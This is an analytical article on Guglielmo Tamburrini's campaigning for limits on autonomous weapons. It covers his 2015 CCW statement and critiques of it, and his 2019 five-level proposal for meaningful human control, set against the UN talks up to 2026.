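# Guglielmo Tamburrini's advocacy on autonomous weapons through ICRAC, USPID and the Stop Killer Robots campaign

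## Who is Tamburrini, and which organisations has he worked with?

Guglielmo Tamburrini is an Italian philosopher of science and technology who has publicly argued for international limits on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. He has done so mainly through two expert groups. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) is made up of academics, lawyers and campaigners, and the Unione degli Scienziati Per Il Disarmo (USPID) is an Italian association of scientists for disarmament. Both belong to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty on these weapons. Governments have discussed the subject in Geneva since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but have so far not adopted any binding rules.

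### From robot ethics to weapons

Tamburrini earned a doctorate in philosophy from Columbia University in 1987 and became professor of philosophy of science and technology at the University of Naples Federico II. He has retired from the chair but remains a research associate at the university, according to the Nexa Center, an internet research centre at the Politecnico di Torino that lists him as a faculty fellow.

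His work on robots began with civilian ones. From 2005 to 2008 he coordinated ETHICBOTS, which his biographies call the first European project on the ethics of robotics. Roboticists and AI researchers worked with philosophers, psychologists and anthropologists to study the moral problems that arise when people and machines work closely together. The project's entry in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, covers software agents, robots that share space with people, and bionic devices inside the body. War appears once, in a long list of concerns, as "responsibilities for (possibly unintended) warfare applications". The list also includes the autonomy and accountability of artificial systems, a topic much closer to his later arguments about weapons. The stated aim was to move attention away from limiting research and towards encouraging and guiding it responsibly, and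 nothing in the plan pointed towards a prohibition. The project also set out to teach researchers to explain themselves to journalists, policy makers and worried citizens.

In 2014 the Regional Council of Tuscany gave Tamburrini the Giulio Preti International Prize for contributing to the dialogue between science, philosophy and democracy. Peruzzi (2009) explains in *The Giulio Preti Prize* that the Council created the prize in 2007 and awards it each year to one Italian and one foreign scholar. Early winners include the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Ian Hacking. The prize has no particular connection with disarmament.

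The biography printed with the abstract of Tamburrini's public talk *Autonomia delle macchine intelligenti e autonomia dell'uomo* lists him as a member of ICRAC since 2012 and of USPID since 2016. In the talk, he discussed autonomous weapons alongside self-driving cars, diagnostic software and the algorithms that decide on bank loans, and asked how far a person must control each of them and answer for what it does. He presented the disagreement as one between an ethics of consequences and a deontological ethics, which judges acts by duties and prohibitions and not by their results alone. For weapons, someone who cares only about consequences will ask whether the machine kills fewer civilians than a soldier would, while a deontologist may hold that a machine should not decide whom to kill even if it would kill fewer.

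He has recently widened his focus to military AI in general. In *Militarization of AI*, the abstract for a lecture in Zagreb, Tamburrini (2024) traced the problem of keeping people in control of warfare to the technical limits of AI and the difficulties people have in working with it. He wrote that the ethical and legal implications "go well beyond autonomous weapons". He lectured on the same theme in Udine that week, and on the erosion of human control over warfare at a summer school in October 2025.

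### What the campaigners want people to control

An autonomous weapon selects its own target, and fairly simple software can do this. For example, a soldier might launch a drone over a stretch of road with instructions to strike armoured vehicles. The drone circles until its software matches something below to a stored profile, then dives, though nobody has looked at that particular vehicle. A drone whose pilot watches a video feed and fires from another continent is not an autonomous weapon, however much of the flying its software does.

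Campaigners respond by demanding meaningful human control, which means that people must have real rather than nominal control over a weapon's choice of targets and its attacks. Stop Killer Robots' *Five years of campaigning, CCW continues* (2018) gives three conditions: the technology must be predictable, the user must have the relevant information, and a person must have the opportunity to judge and intervene in time. An officer who has four seconds to approve each strike with a click, and sees only a coloured box on a map, has only nominal control.

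The campaign adds that control at the design stage and at first deployment is not enough, because the law places obligations on commanders for each attack. Otherwise, a government could count careful programming and a deliberate launch as human control, and so accept the principle while continuing to build the weapons. The three conditions also don't specify how much predictability, information and time to decide they require, so a treaty would have to. Tamburrini and Daniele Amoroso, a legal scholar at the University of Cagliari and fellow ICRAC member, addressed this problem in a 2019 working paper.

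The legal obligations come from international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, and three recur throughout the debate. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians. A farmer carrying a rifle to guard his goats is not a target, though he may look like one to a sensor. Proportionality forbids an attack likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. For example, a commander may not flatten a crowded apartment block to destroy one parked truck. Precaution obliges attackers to do what they feasibly can to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if circumstances change, such as when a bus drives onto a bridge that a pilot is about to bomb.

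### ICRAC and Stop Killer Robots

The roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded ICRAC in 2009. It is unrelated to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which also takes part in the Geneva talks and wants binding rules. ICRAC's aims were broad from the start. In its mission statement, it proposes a prohibition on armed autonomous unmanned systems because "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". It also wants bans on robot weapons in space and on arming unmanned systems with nuclear weapons, as well as limits on the range and armament of systems that a person operates. It is also concerned that robots could make armed conflict easier to start.

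ICRAC co-founded Stop Killer Robots and has a seat on its steering committee. The coalition formed in October 2012 and launched publicly in London in April 2013. It now has more than 250 member organisations, according to its *About Us* page. Some of its members had already worked together for the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers.

The coalition's demands have shifted somewhat. At its launch it sought a complete, preventive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. By 2018 it wanted a new CCW protocol to require meaningful human control over attacks and prohibit systems that do not allow it, and it hoped for a treaty by the end of 2019. Today it calls more loosely for "new international law on autonomy in weapons systems". A pure ban requires defining one class of weapon to prohibit, while a duty of control can also cover weapons that remain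 legal.

ICRAC lists Tamburrini, a philosopher from Naples, as a member, though not in its leadership. ICRAC (2015) records that he delivered its statement to a CCW meeting of experts on 16 April 2015. His 2019 paper with Amoroso appeared in ICRAC's own series, and ICRAC prepared it for distribution at that August's CCW session. Its publication in that series reflects a rule of the talks. Registered non-governmental organisations may attend, speak and hold lunchtime events, but the CCW accepts working papers only from other participants, chiefly states. Stop Killer Robots therefore had to circulate its own briefing note in 2018.

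### USPID and the Italian network

Scientists and researchers founded USPID in 1982 to provide information and analysis on arms control and disarmament, a task that its members regard as a moral imperative for their profession. USPID cooperates with the Pugwash Conferences, the scientists' movement that shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, and with ISODARCO, a school that has run international courses on disarmament since 1966. Tamburrini is also a member of ISODARCO.

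The Nexa Center describes Tamburrini as a member of USPID's scientific board, and the flyer for his Udine lecture, *Militarizzazione dell'IA* (Tamburrini, 2024), lists him on USPID's scientific council. He also wrote the first chapter of *Lo stato dell'Intelligenza Artificiale in ambito militare e le prospettive di regolazione* (Battistelli, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2025), a report on military AI and the prospects for regulating it. The research institute Archivio Disarmo produced the report in collaboration with USPID, with support from Italy's foreign ministry.

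Stop Killer Robots' *Member organisations* lists three Italian members: USPID, Archivio Disarmo and Rete Italiana Pace e Disarmo, the Italian Network for Peace and Disarmament. The network was founded in 2004 as Rete Italiana per il Disarmo and took its current name in 2020, when it merged with another peace coalition. It relaunched the international campaign in Italy in 2013 with practical help from the Italian campaign against landmines. Its campaigns coordinator, Francesco Vignarca, also coordinates the Italian branch of Stop Killer Robots. Tamburrini's biographies mention no post in the network or in Stop Killer Robots itself, and his formal ties to the campaign are through ICRAC and USPID.

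Rete Italiana per il Disarmo set out its case in *Note sulla campagna "Stop Killer Robots" e sul tema della armi totalmente* (2013). It argued that robots lack the judgement needed for distinction and proportionality, especially in wars where fighters wear no uniform and a soldier has to work out a person's intentions. It also argued that nobody could say whether the commander, the programmer or the maker of one of the many components would be responsible for an unlawful killing. It warned that states would race to match one another, and that governments might go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers.

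The note concedes that autonomous weapons might react faster and more precisely than people, and that they do not get tired, frightened or angry. But it argues that they also lack the compassion that sometimes stops soldiers from killing civilians, and that semi-autonomous weapons could deliver many of the same benefits with a person still deciding.

The network is less persuasive on why it wants a ban rather than regulation. It says that regulated weapons would still exist, and would therefore reach repressive regimes and armed groups that ignore rules. That is true, but a treaty ban binds only the states that join it, and the same regimes could stay out. The network's precedent is the 1995 agreement in which states banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them. Autonomy is harder to isolate and give up than that narrow kind of device, because engineers can add it to drones, missiles,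 boats and ground vehicles, often through software.

The preventive part of the argument has also weakened over time. In 2013 the network wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. By November 2026 activists were saying that armed drones able to strike targets independently had already been used in a few conflict zones, though not widely.

### The UN talks, 2013 to 2026

The UN Human Rights Council held the first multilateral debate on autonomous weapons in May 2013. At the end of that year, the parties to the CCW agreed to discuss them too. The convention dates from 1980 and restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, including one that bans blinding lasers, so it seemed a suitable forum. More than 80 states took part in three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016. The parties then created a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November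 2017.

By April 2018 nearly all of the 90 or so countries in the debate had acknowledged a need to keep some form of human control over the use of force, according to the campaign, but only 22 had endorsed a ban. The CCW decides by consensus, so any one party can block a result.

Supporters of new rules opened a second track of talks at the General Assembly in New York, which votes by majority. The Assembly adopted resolution 78/241 on autonomous weapons in December 2023, and resolution 79/62 later led to informal consultations in May 2025. Assembly resolutions do not bind states as a treaty would, but the New York meetings covered topics neglected in Geneva. Speaking for ICRAC, Asaro thanked the organisers for a session on ethics and said that ethics had not been the main focus of the Geneva discussions for many years.

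The expert group meanwhile spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. The draft combined prohibitions with regulations, and by September 2026 it set some specific requirements for human control, which Bonnie Docherty described in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). These included a responsible chain of command, limits on the types of target and on the time, area and number of engagements, and a means of deactivating the weapon. Only a person could change the weapon's targets or mission parameters. Docherty urged states to adopt the text as it stood or in a stronger form, though she also wanted the prohibitions to cover weapons that target people.

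Brazil, Austria and five other countries then proposed opening negotiations at the CCW conference in Geneva that November, but the parties did not agree to this. After a last session that ran past four in the morning on 21 November 2026, they agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters account carried by The News International, reports that around 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the final text leaves open whether the rules will be legally binding.

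The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the deal a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament. A diplomat from a country that favours new law found it "disappointing but could have been much worse". Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, said the delay put civilians at risk. Some observers and former military officials now want states to consider a process outside the CCW, where no single government could hold up the rest. Supporters of the landmine ban took that route in the 1990s and secured a treaty, though the United States and Russia did not sign it.

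## What did he tell UN delegates in 2015, and does the argument hold?

On the morning of 16 April 2015, Tamburrini spoke for ICRAC at the CCW's second meeting of experts on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The session covered "overarching issues", mainly ethics and human rights. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign Delegation List* (2015) names him as one of 12 people attending for ICRAC. In *Report on Activities*, her record of the week, campaign coordinator Wareham (2015) paraphrased many of the governments that spoke in the session but wrote of his contribution only that "ICRAC made an intervention."

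This seems to be the only time he has addressed a UN meeting on these weapons. ICRAC's website has no other statement under his name. He is not among the seven people from ICRAC listed for the 2016 meeting in Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign Delegation* (2016), or the seven listed for April 2018 in Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018). An ICRAC speaker addressed the expert group on human control in 2019, but Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous* (2019) identifies the speaker only as "Mr.", so there is no good reason to credit Tamburrini with the statement.

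### The two arguments

The first argument in the statement, which ICRAC published in full, was legal. Tamburrini said that experts in computer science, AI and robotics agreed that no autonomous weapon using current or foreseeable technology could apply distinction, proportionality and precaution as well as an experienced human commander, because such weapons perceive and reason too poorly. He said that nobody could reliably predict how an adaptive weapon would behave or what would happen when several interacted, and that nobody could realistically estimate when, if ever, engineers would overcome these problems. He concluded that there was "overwhelming moral support" for clear operational criteria to keep every weapon system under firm human control.

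His second argument was about global security. Swarms of autonomous weapons could launch coordinated attacks on many military targets at once, and he feared that they would start an arms race and destabilise the world, "up to and including the nuclear domain". He argued that we must judge an international rule by its expected benefits and harms for everyone. Permitting the weapons might give some armies an advantage and put fewer soldiers at risk, but he considered these benefits local, short-term and "largely outweighed" by the harm to humanity as a whole. He therefore wanted a ban on developing, producing and deploying the weapons.

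ICRAC's speakers shared the security argument that week. Gubrud (2015), in *ICRAC opening statement to the 2015 UN CCW Expert Meeting*, had already warned of proliferation and arms races and pointed delegates to a new leaflet on the subject. On the afternoon of the 16th, Peter Asaro said in a second statement for ICRAC (2015) that autonomous weapons would make pre-emptive attacks, including nuclear ones, more likely.

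### Why only the first depends on the technology

The first argument would no longer hold if autonomous weapons one day proved able to obey the law, as Tamburrini (2018) accepted in *Per la messa al bando delle armi autonome*. Tamburrini (2016), in *On banning autonomous weapons systems*, had used it to support a moratorium on their development, production and deployment at least until they can respect the law. He wrote that commanders should refuse to deploy them in the meantime.

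He gave the example of the SGR-A1, a robotic sentry gun on the border between the two Koreas that can fire without a person's approval. Nobody may enter the demilitarised zone, so the gun mainly has to tell people from animals and moving branches. It is bad at recognising a soldier who is wounded, or who surrenders in any way other than standing upright, facing forwards with both hands up. Tamburrini also doubted that it could tell someone fleeing south from an attacker. Most battlefields are much less orderly, and the enemy tries to cause surprises, so engineers would need to test a weapon against events they had not foreseen.

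In *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017) gave an example about proportionality. A commander can choose between an attack that would achieve a lot but kill many civilians and a weaker one that would probably kill none. The commander judges the first attack proportionate, but rejects it because the killings would damage the soldiers' morale and eventually the whole campaign. Amoroso and Tamburrini doubted that a machine could gauge such effects. They may be right, but the example does not show a machine breaking the rule of proportionality, since the commander has already decided that the first attack would be lawful.

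Better technology doesn't remove the second argument and might strengthen it. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. If a very fast swarm could destroy an enemy's nuclear arsenal, the side with the swarm would have a reason to strike first. Missile silos are military targets, so a swarm that distinguished perfectly between soldiers and civilians could be just as destabilising.

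### Did the experts agree?

There was considerable agreement about the technology, though less than Tamburrini claimed. According to Wareham, the British delegation listed ten questions that targeting staff have to answer, and said no robot could answer them, even with the technology envisaged for the future. German delegates also thought the weapons would not be able to comply. But in the same session as Tamburrini, the French delegation said it was "too early to say", since much would depend on where armies used the weapons. Swedish delegates thought there was too much uncertainty to judge in general whether the weapons were lawful.

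The invited experts also differed. Darren Ansell warned that faulty or inadequately tested software could kill people by accident, which supports Tamburrini. The AI researcher Stuart Russell urged governments to act soon because AI was advancing rapidly. This is a good reason for a treaty, but it weakens predictions about what "foreseeable" technology cannot do. Russell also said that AI and robotics researchers were still deciding on their position. More than 3,000 of them signed an open letter for a ban later that year, but as Tamburrini noted, its reasons were mainly about an arms race. In ICRAC's closing statement (2015), Matthew Bolton said the finding that the weapons could not comply came from research by ICRAC's own experts.

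The best evidence for Tamburrini's technical claim comes from Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who opposes a ban and believes that robots could eventually behave better than soldiers in war. But as Tamburrini pointed out, Arkin wrote in 2013 that this was not a short-term goal and that "profound technological challenges" remained. Arkin also supported a moratorium until tests showed that the weapons would very probably obey the law as well as competent soldiers.

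There was much less agreement about what to do. Two of the three invited legal experts, William Boothby and Eric Talbot Jensen, thought existing law was sufficient and rejected both a ban and a moratorium, preferring to rely on states' legal reviews of new weapons. The third, Kathleen Lawand of the ICRC, thought national reviews could not settle everything and wanted the international talks to continue. Arms Control Today's *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes* (2015) reported that there was widespread agreement that controlling the weapons was important but none on how to do it, and that only a small group of states were calling for a ban.

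The British even used the technical premise to argue against new rules. They said that autonomous weapons did not exist and might never exist, and that existing law could cope with further automation. Amoroso and Tamburrini explained that this argument relied on a very demanding definition, under which an autonomous system must understand "higher level intent". They preferred the American definition, which requires only that a weapon select and attack targets by itself. Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, meets that definition in practice because its operators have only a split second to stop it.

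If Iron Dome counts as an autonomous weapon, the 2015 claim that no such weapon can comply was too broad, because Iron Dome already does a job in which it hardly ever has to tell soldiers from civilians. By 2017, Amoroso and Tamburrini argued for a moratorium only where distinction and proportionality pose significant problems.

Tamburrini's claim that experts also agreed about global security had a weaker basis. A panel on the Tuesday had discussed arms races and instability, but also military advantages such as lower costs and better battlefield awareness. One of its five speakers, Heather Roff, was from ICRAC. The panel devoted to security did not meet until the afternoon, after he had spoken.

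### What the United States and Arkin reply

The U.S. Delegation (2015) took a different approach in the same session, saying that people should ask the moral questions about "a particular weapon for a particular use in a particular context", and not about autonomous weapons as a category. It denied that the whole category is prohibited by the Martens Clause, a provision that appeals to the principles of humanity and the public conscience where no specific rule applies. It said autonomous weapons might continue a trend towards more precise weapons that cause less collateral damage. It answered the worry that these weapons would make war easier by saying that governments might also be more willing to undertake peacekeeping missions or stop atrocities if they could send machines.

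Asking what a weapon will do in a particular setting is sensible, as Tamburrini's own example of the Korean sentry gun shows, but this approach is badly suited to the problem of an arms race. Ten countries could each review a new swarm, correctly find that it could be used lawfully, and together produce the race he feared. The delegation's statement did not discuss arms races or nuclear stability. Tamburrini was comparing two rules for all states, one permitting the weapons and one prohibiting them, and reviews of individual weapons don't make that comparison.

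Arkin argues that autonomous weapons could save lives on the battlefield. A robot does not need to protect itself, so its designers could have it hold fire until it was clear that a person was hostile. It would not panic or want revenge. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, which supports Arkin, asks only that a robot do better than the average human soldier, and cites a US Army survey from Iraq in which soldiers admitted to war crimes or reported seeing them. This standard is lower than the one in Tamburrini's statement, which is an experienced commander. The lower standard seems fairer if the robot would replace an ordinary soldier, but a robot that also decided whether an attack was proportionate would be doing a commander's job.

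Tamburrini granted, for the sake of argument, that Arkin's robots would work. He replied that Arkin had taken a "narrow" view of consequences, counting only what happens on the battlefield and assuming that everything else stays the same. A "wide" view also includes new wars, arms races, terrorists and repressive governments getting hold of the weapons, and the effects on nuclear deterrence. The robots might kill fewer people in each war but cause more wars. This is a good reply, and some defenders of autonomy don't address it. For example, *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), an article on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues for continued development but explicitly sets arms races aside.

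### Do the costs outweigh the benefits?

In 2015, Tamburrini asserted without argument that the dangers of autonomous weapons outweigh the expected reduction in casualties. That is understandable in a short speech, but his longer texts don't fully support the claim either. They explain how autonomous weapons could cause harm without estimating how likely or how large the harms are. Amoroso and Tamburrini listed the dangers and then drew the same conclusion.

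The 2018 chapter comes closest to an argument. Tamburrini wrote that it is hard to think of a worse outcome than nuclear war, for this generation or any later one. If an outcome is bad enough, even a small increase in its probability matters more than many lives saved in ordinary wars. If a nuclear war would kill 100 million people, and autonomous weapons raised its annual probability by one in 100,000, they would cause 1,000 more deaths a year on average. They would have to save more lives than that to be worthwhile. If they raised the probability by one in ten million, the average would be only ten deaths a year. The conclusion depends heavily on the size of this increase, which nobody in this debate seems to know.

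Amoroso and Tamburrini argued that autonomous weapons would make wars easier to start, since voters restrain their governments because they don't want their own soldiers to die. They cited the American and British decisions not to attack Syria in 2013. But those governments were considering air and missile strikes, which would have put few of their soldiers at risk, and the public opposed the strikes anyway. Remotely piloted drones also keep soldiers out of danger, so a ban on autonomous weapons would leave much of this problem in place.

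The argument also depends on how well a ban would work. Tamburrini compared a world that permits the weapons with one that prohibits them, but under a real treaty some states would refuse to join and others would cheat. He cited the bans on biological and chemical weapons as precedents, and noted that scientists inspect factories and laboratories to enforce them. But he also observed that an autonomous sentry gun can differ from an ordinary one only by a switch between two modes, which an army could flip after the inspectors left. Russell was more optimistic and told the 2015 meeting that it should be possible to examine a weapon's hardware or software and decide whether it allows meaningful human control.

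*Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024) argues that defenders of the weapons must show that the weapons can comply with the law, which helps Tamburrini's first argument. But it also argues that supporters of a ban must prove their other objections, which hurts his second. It concludes that security concerns justify regulation but not a ban.

Amoroso and Tamburrini had conceded much of this in 2017. They wrote that the argument from consequences, taken alone, gives "limited support only" for a ban, because narrower restrictions might prevent the destabilising effects. Iron Dome and sentry guns don't threaten global stability, and a separate agreement could keep the weapons from terrorists and repressive regimes. In his slides for a lecture that January, *Ethical and legal reasons for banning Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), Tamburrini noted that the argument does not cover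 weapons that kill people without destabilising anything. The 2018 chapter makes the stronger claim that the wide view of consequences is the most convincing basis for a ban. But he seems to have written it earlier, since it describes the April 2016 UN meeting as still to come.

The 2017 paper's solution was to combine the argument with others based on duties to preserve accountability and respect human dignity, which apply whenever a machine decides to kill someone. These duties override any appeal to better consequences, so consequences decide only where the duties don't apply. For example, an unmanned underwater vehicle that follows a submarine carrying nuclear missiles could undermine deterrence without hurting anyone. It would have to be autonomous, because radio signals travel badly through seawater. Amoroso and Tamburrini wanted their argument to support prohibiting this too. However,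 a vehicle that only follows the submarine and reports its position does not attack anything, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover it.

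## What rules for human control did he propose to the UN talks in 2019?

By 2019 most governments at the Geneva talks agreed that people should keep control over weapons, but not on what they had to control or how closely. Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed an answer in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019), which ICRAC issued as its Working Paper 4 for the expert group's August session. In *Filling the Empty Box*, a shorter version from the same year, they called the requirement of meaningful human control "little more than an empty box". They tried to give it content by asking why anyone wants human control and deriving from each reason a job that the person in control has to do.

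### Why should a person be in control?

One reason for human control is compliance with international humanitarian law. Amoroso and Tamburrini repeated the claim that autonomous weapons could not comply, and added that software based on machine learning makes strange mistakes that a person would easily notice. Their 2021 revision of the proposal mentioned tests in which researchers got such software to mistake a school bus for an ostrich and a turtle for a rifle. They therefore wanted a person to act as a fail-safe, stopping a malfunction before it led to an attack on civilians. This is a better argument than the one Tamburrini gave in 2015, because it could still hold if the technology improved greatly. Even if a weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, a person might catch some of those that remained. But the person might also overrule the machine when it was right, so the argument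 works only if this does less harm than the mistakes the person prevents.

Another reason is accountability. Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys a bus full of civilians. The commander says nobody could have foreseen it, the programmers say they did not choose the target, and the officials who approved the weapon say they could not test it in every situation. A court can convict someone of a war crime only if that person had a guilty state of mind, and perhaps none of them did. Human control must therefore ensure that someone can be held responsible for each attack.

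The philosopher Susanne Burri thinks this worry is manageable. A conscientious commander would use the weapon only where it can reliably identify legitimate targets, and a commander who used it elsewhere would be responsible for the results. Amoroso and Tamburrini replied in 2021 that commanders often cannot know whether a battlefield meets this condition, especially if it is crowded and the enemy also has autonomous machines. A commander who is aware of this uncertainty and launches the weapon anyway seems reckless. The 2019 paper lists recklessness among the guilty states of mind, which would make the gap in accountability fairly small. The 2021 version lists only intent and knowledge, which is closer to the statute of the International Criminal Court and leaves a larger gap. Amoroso and Tamburrini also denied that governments could close the gap by paying compensation, since criminal law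 exists to punish individuals and condemn what they did.

The last reason is human dignity. Amoroso and Tamburrini hold that only a moral agent may decide to take a life, because otherwise the victim cannot appeal to the humanity of whoever is on the other side. Burri answered that a machine following its algorithms is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. They replied that deciding whether to kill someone involves more than checking that the person is a legitimate target, since a soldier can spare an enemy whom the law permits him to kill.

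But people under artillery fire can't appeal to anyone either, and artillery would remain legal under the proposal. The argument is more plausible if it requires only that some person intended to attack that particular target. Amoroso and Tamburrini moved towards this version in 2021, when they wrote that life-or-death decisions should be traceable to human intentions.

### The five levels

To say how much control is enough, Amoroso and Tamburrini adapted a scale devised by Noel Sharkey of ICRAC.

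| Level | Who does what | When the proposal permits it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the targets and starts the attack | By default |
| L2 | Software suggests several targets and a person chooses among them | By default |
| L3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack | By agreed exception, mainly for targets planned in advance or places without civilians |
| L4 | Software selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort | By agreed exception, for defensive systems |
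| L5 | Software selects and attacks targets within goals set beforehand, with no further human involvement | Never |

At the fourth level (L4) of Sharkey's original scale, the supervisor had only a limited time to veto an attack. Sharkey considered this unacceptable because people in a hurry tend to go along with the machine. Amoroso and Tamburrini's description of L4 leaves out the time limit, which makes the level sound safer even though the supervisor has no more time.

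An autonomous weapon in the usual sense works at L4 or L5, since at L3 a person approves each attack. The proposal would prohibit all autonomous weapons apart from a few defensive ones, although it looks like regulation and is more flexible than the ban Tamburrini had called for in 2015.

States would write each exception as an "if-then" rule. The "if" part describes what the weapon does, where it does it and how. What it does covers whether it attacks or defends, whether planners chose the target in advance, and whether there are people in or near the target. Location matters mainly because civilians, friendly forces or the enemy's autonomous systems may be present. The "then" part sets the level of human control required. In an example from 2021, if a weapon only defends against objects and operates in a sufficiently orderly setting, then an operator must supervise its choice of targets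 and be able to override that choice. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons already has a rule based on location, which forbids dropping them from the air on a military target among a concentration of civilians.

How a weapon works can also count against an exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini wanted states to lean towards L1 and L2 if a weapon loiters, learns how to make decisions or operates in a swarm, because these abilities make its behaviour harder to predict. Israel's Harpy NG, for example, can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars to destroy. An officer who launches it in the morning cannot know whether the enemy will have parked a mobile radar next to a school by the afternoon.

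### From Iron Dome to the Brimstone missile

Iron Dome, the American Phalanx and the German MANTIS shoot down incoming rockets, shells or missiles, and Amoroso and Tamburrini allowed them to operate at L4. The 2019 paper made this exception for weapons with "exclusively defensive functions", which could arguably include a gun that shoots at attacking soldiers. The 2021 version excluded such a gun by requiring that the weapon defend only against objects.

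L3 is enough if planners have already chosen a target, such as an ammunition depot. The operator then only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed, for instance that refugees have not camped beside the depot. L3 is also the minimum for a weapon that attacks people in a desert or on the high seas, where there are no civilians, because someone still has to check whether an enemy is wounded or surrendering. The South Korean sentry gun falls under this rule, which makes sense because it recognises surrender poorly.

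Guided missiles are harder to classify. Some can be fired in a salvo at a group of tanks and coordinate in flight so that no two hit the same one. Amoroso and Tamburrini counted this as L1, although each missile picks its own tank, which resembles L5. They reasoned that the operator has ordered the destruction of that specific line of tanks, so the decision is clearly the operator's.

Amoroso and Tamburrini treated the British Brimstone missile differently when it searches for targets inside a "kill box", an area that the operator marks out. The missile cannot loiter and is wasted if it finds no targets, so the operator has to be confident that there are some in the box. Even so, nobody has chosen the particular vehicle it hits. They called this a borderline case and refused to make an exception for it.

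The distinction is reasonable, but it is a matter of degree. If the operator draws a very small box around the line of tanks, the two cases become almost the same. Amoroso and Tamburrini conceded that limits on area and time could be strict enough to make the decisions traceable to a person, but they didn't say how strict. A treaty would need some way to decide this, since armies that wanted more autonomy would presumably claim their boxes were small enough.

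Amoroso and Tamburrini also appealed to the history of the Brimstone missile. An early version worked only autonomously, which was incompatible with the British rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version that let a person select the target with a laser. They inferred that even the users of such weapons dispute whether autonomous attack is acceptable. That inference holds for Afghanistan, where fighters and civilians were often close together, but the history is weaker evidence about a tank battle in open country. The new missile also kept its autonomous mode alongside the laser.

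### What the treaty would contain

Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed a convention, or a new CCW protocol, with a preamble setting out the ethical and legal concerns that governments and courts would have to consider when interpreting the rest. A general article would require meaningful human control over all weapons, followed by parts on training, design and use. Training would teach soldiers where autonomous targeting goes wrong and how to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

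The part on design would require weapons to give operators information they can understand, and reasons for what the software suggests or is about to do. An officer could judge a target better by seeing the image and the features the software had relied on than by reading a label such as "vehicle, 87 per cent". Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledged that deep neural networks, which then gave the best results, mostly could not provide such explanations. They concluded in the working paper that weapons that do not meet these requirements are incompatible with meaningful human control. Taken literally, this would have excluded much of the best target-recognition software even at L2 and L3, where a person makes the final choice. In *Filling the Empty Box* they acknowledged the difficulty without drawing that conclusion.

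The part on use would contain the default and its exceptions. States would also have to tell one another which weapons they wanted to exempt and why. Amoroso and Tamburrini left verification mostly to others, but adopted a suggestion by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann of ICRAC that states keep a record of every engagement. A treaty organisation could ask for the records if it had good evidence of illegal autonomous attacks. This would partly solve the problem of weapons that can be switched to autonomous mode, since inspectors would examine what the weapon had done, but they would be relying on records kept by the suspected government.

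Amoroso and Tamburrini hoped that the exceptions would reassure governments that did not want to lose systems like Iron Dome. The procedure for granting them might have the opposite effect, because in the 2021 version states must agree by consensus that a lower level of control is sufficient. A government hostile to Israel could therefore block an exception for Iron Dome, and Israel would be unlikely to join such a treaty unless the exception was already in it.

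An alternative is to let each state decide for itself through strict national reviews of new weapons, which Switzerland proposed and many military powers liked. Amoroso and Tamburrini replied in 2021 that countries can use very different criteria in their reviews. They thought the American rules of the time were quite close to their own proposal, but senior officials could override those rules. They similarly criticized the ICRC's 2021 proposal because it had no equally restrictive default for weapons it did not prohibit. The main advantage of their scheme is that a government with a new kind of weapon has to ask for permission first, and cannot simply wait for others to prohibit it.

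### Is it enough to control the planning?

The Dutch government defended an approach known as the "wider loop", in which commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack, by choosing the target, the weapon, and the area and time in which it will operate. The weapon can then carry out the attack on its own. In 2018 Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch researcher on military targeting, supported a similar view by describing how armed forces work. Many people contribute to an attack well before anybody releases a weapon, and a pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb may never see the target, so debates about the last person to press a button miss most of the control that militaries exercise.

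Amoroso and Tamburrini accepted that planning could be enough, or nearly enough, for targets that people have identified in advance, so they allowed L3 for those targets. But planning doesn't help with targets that appear during a mission. A state has a duty to take care to protect civilians throughout an attack, and it cannot do so if its soldiers have no means of intervening after launch.

Ekelhof's description usefully corrects the five levels, which make it sound as though one person and one computer divide the work. At L1 the pilot may be relying entirely on somebody else's judgement, but someone in the chain did choose the building that the satellite-guided bomb hits. When a missile finds its own target in a kill box, no one has chosen that target, however many people helped to plan the mission.

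A related claim is that an autonomous weapon is already under human control because it carries out its programming. American officials, for example, said in 2018 that machines should help to "effectuate the intention of commanders". The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has given a more precise account of control. He holds that a commander controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would occur when the commander gave the order and would not occur otherwise. The outcome can be probabilistic, since no weapon works every time.

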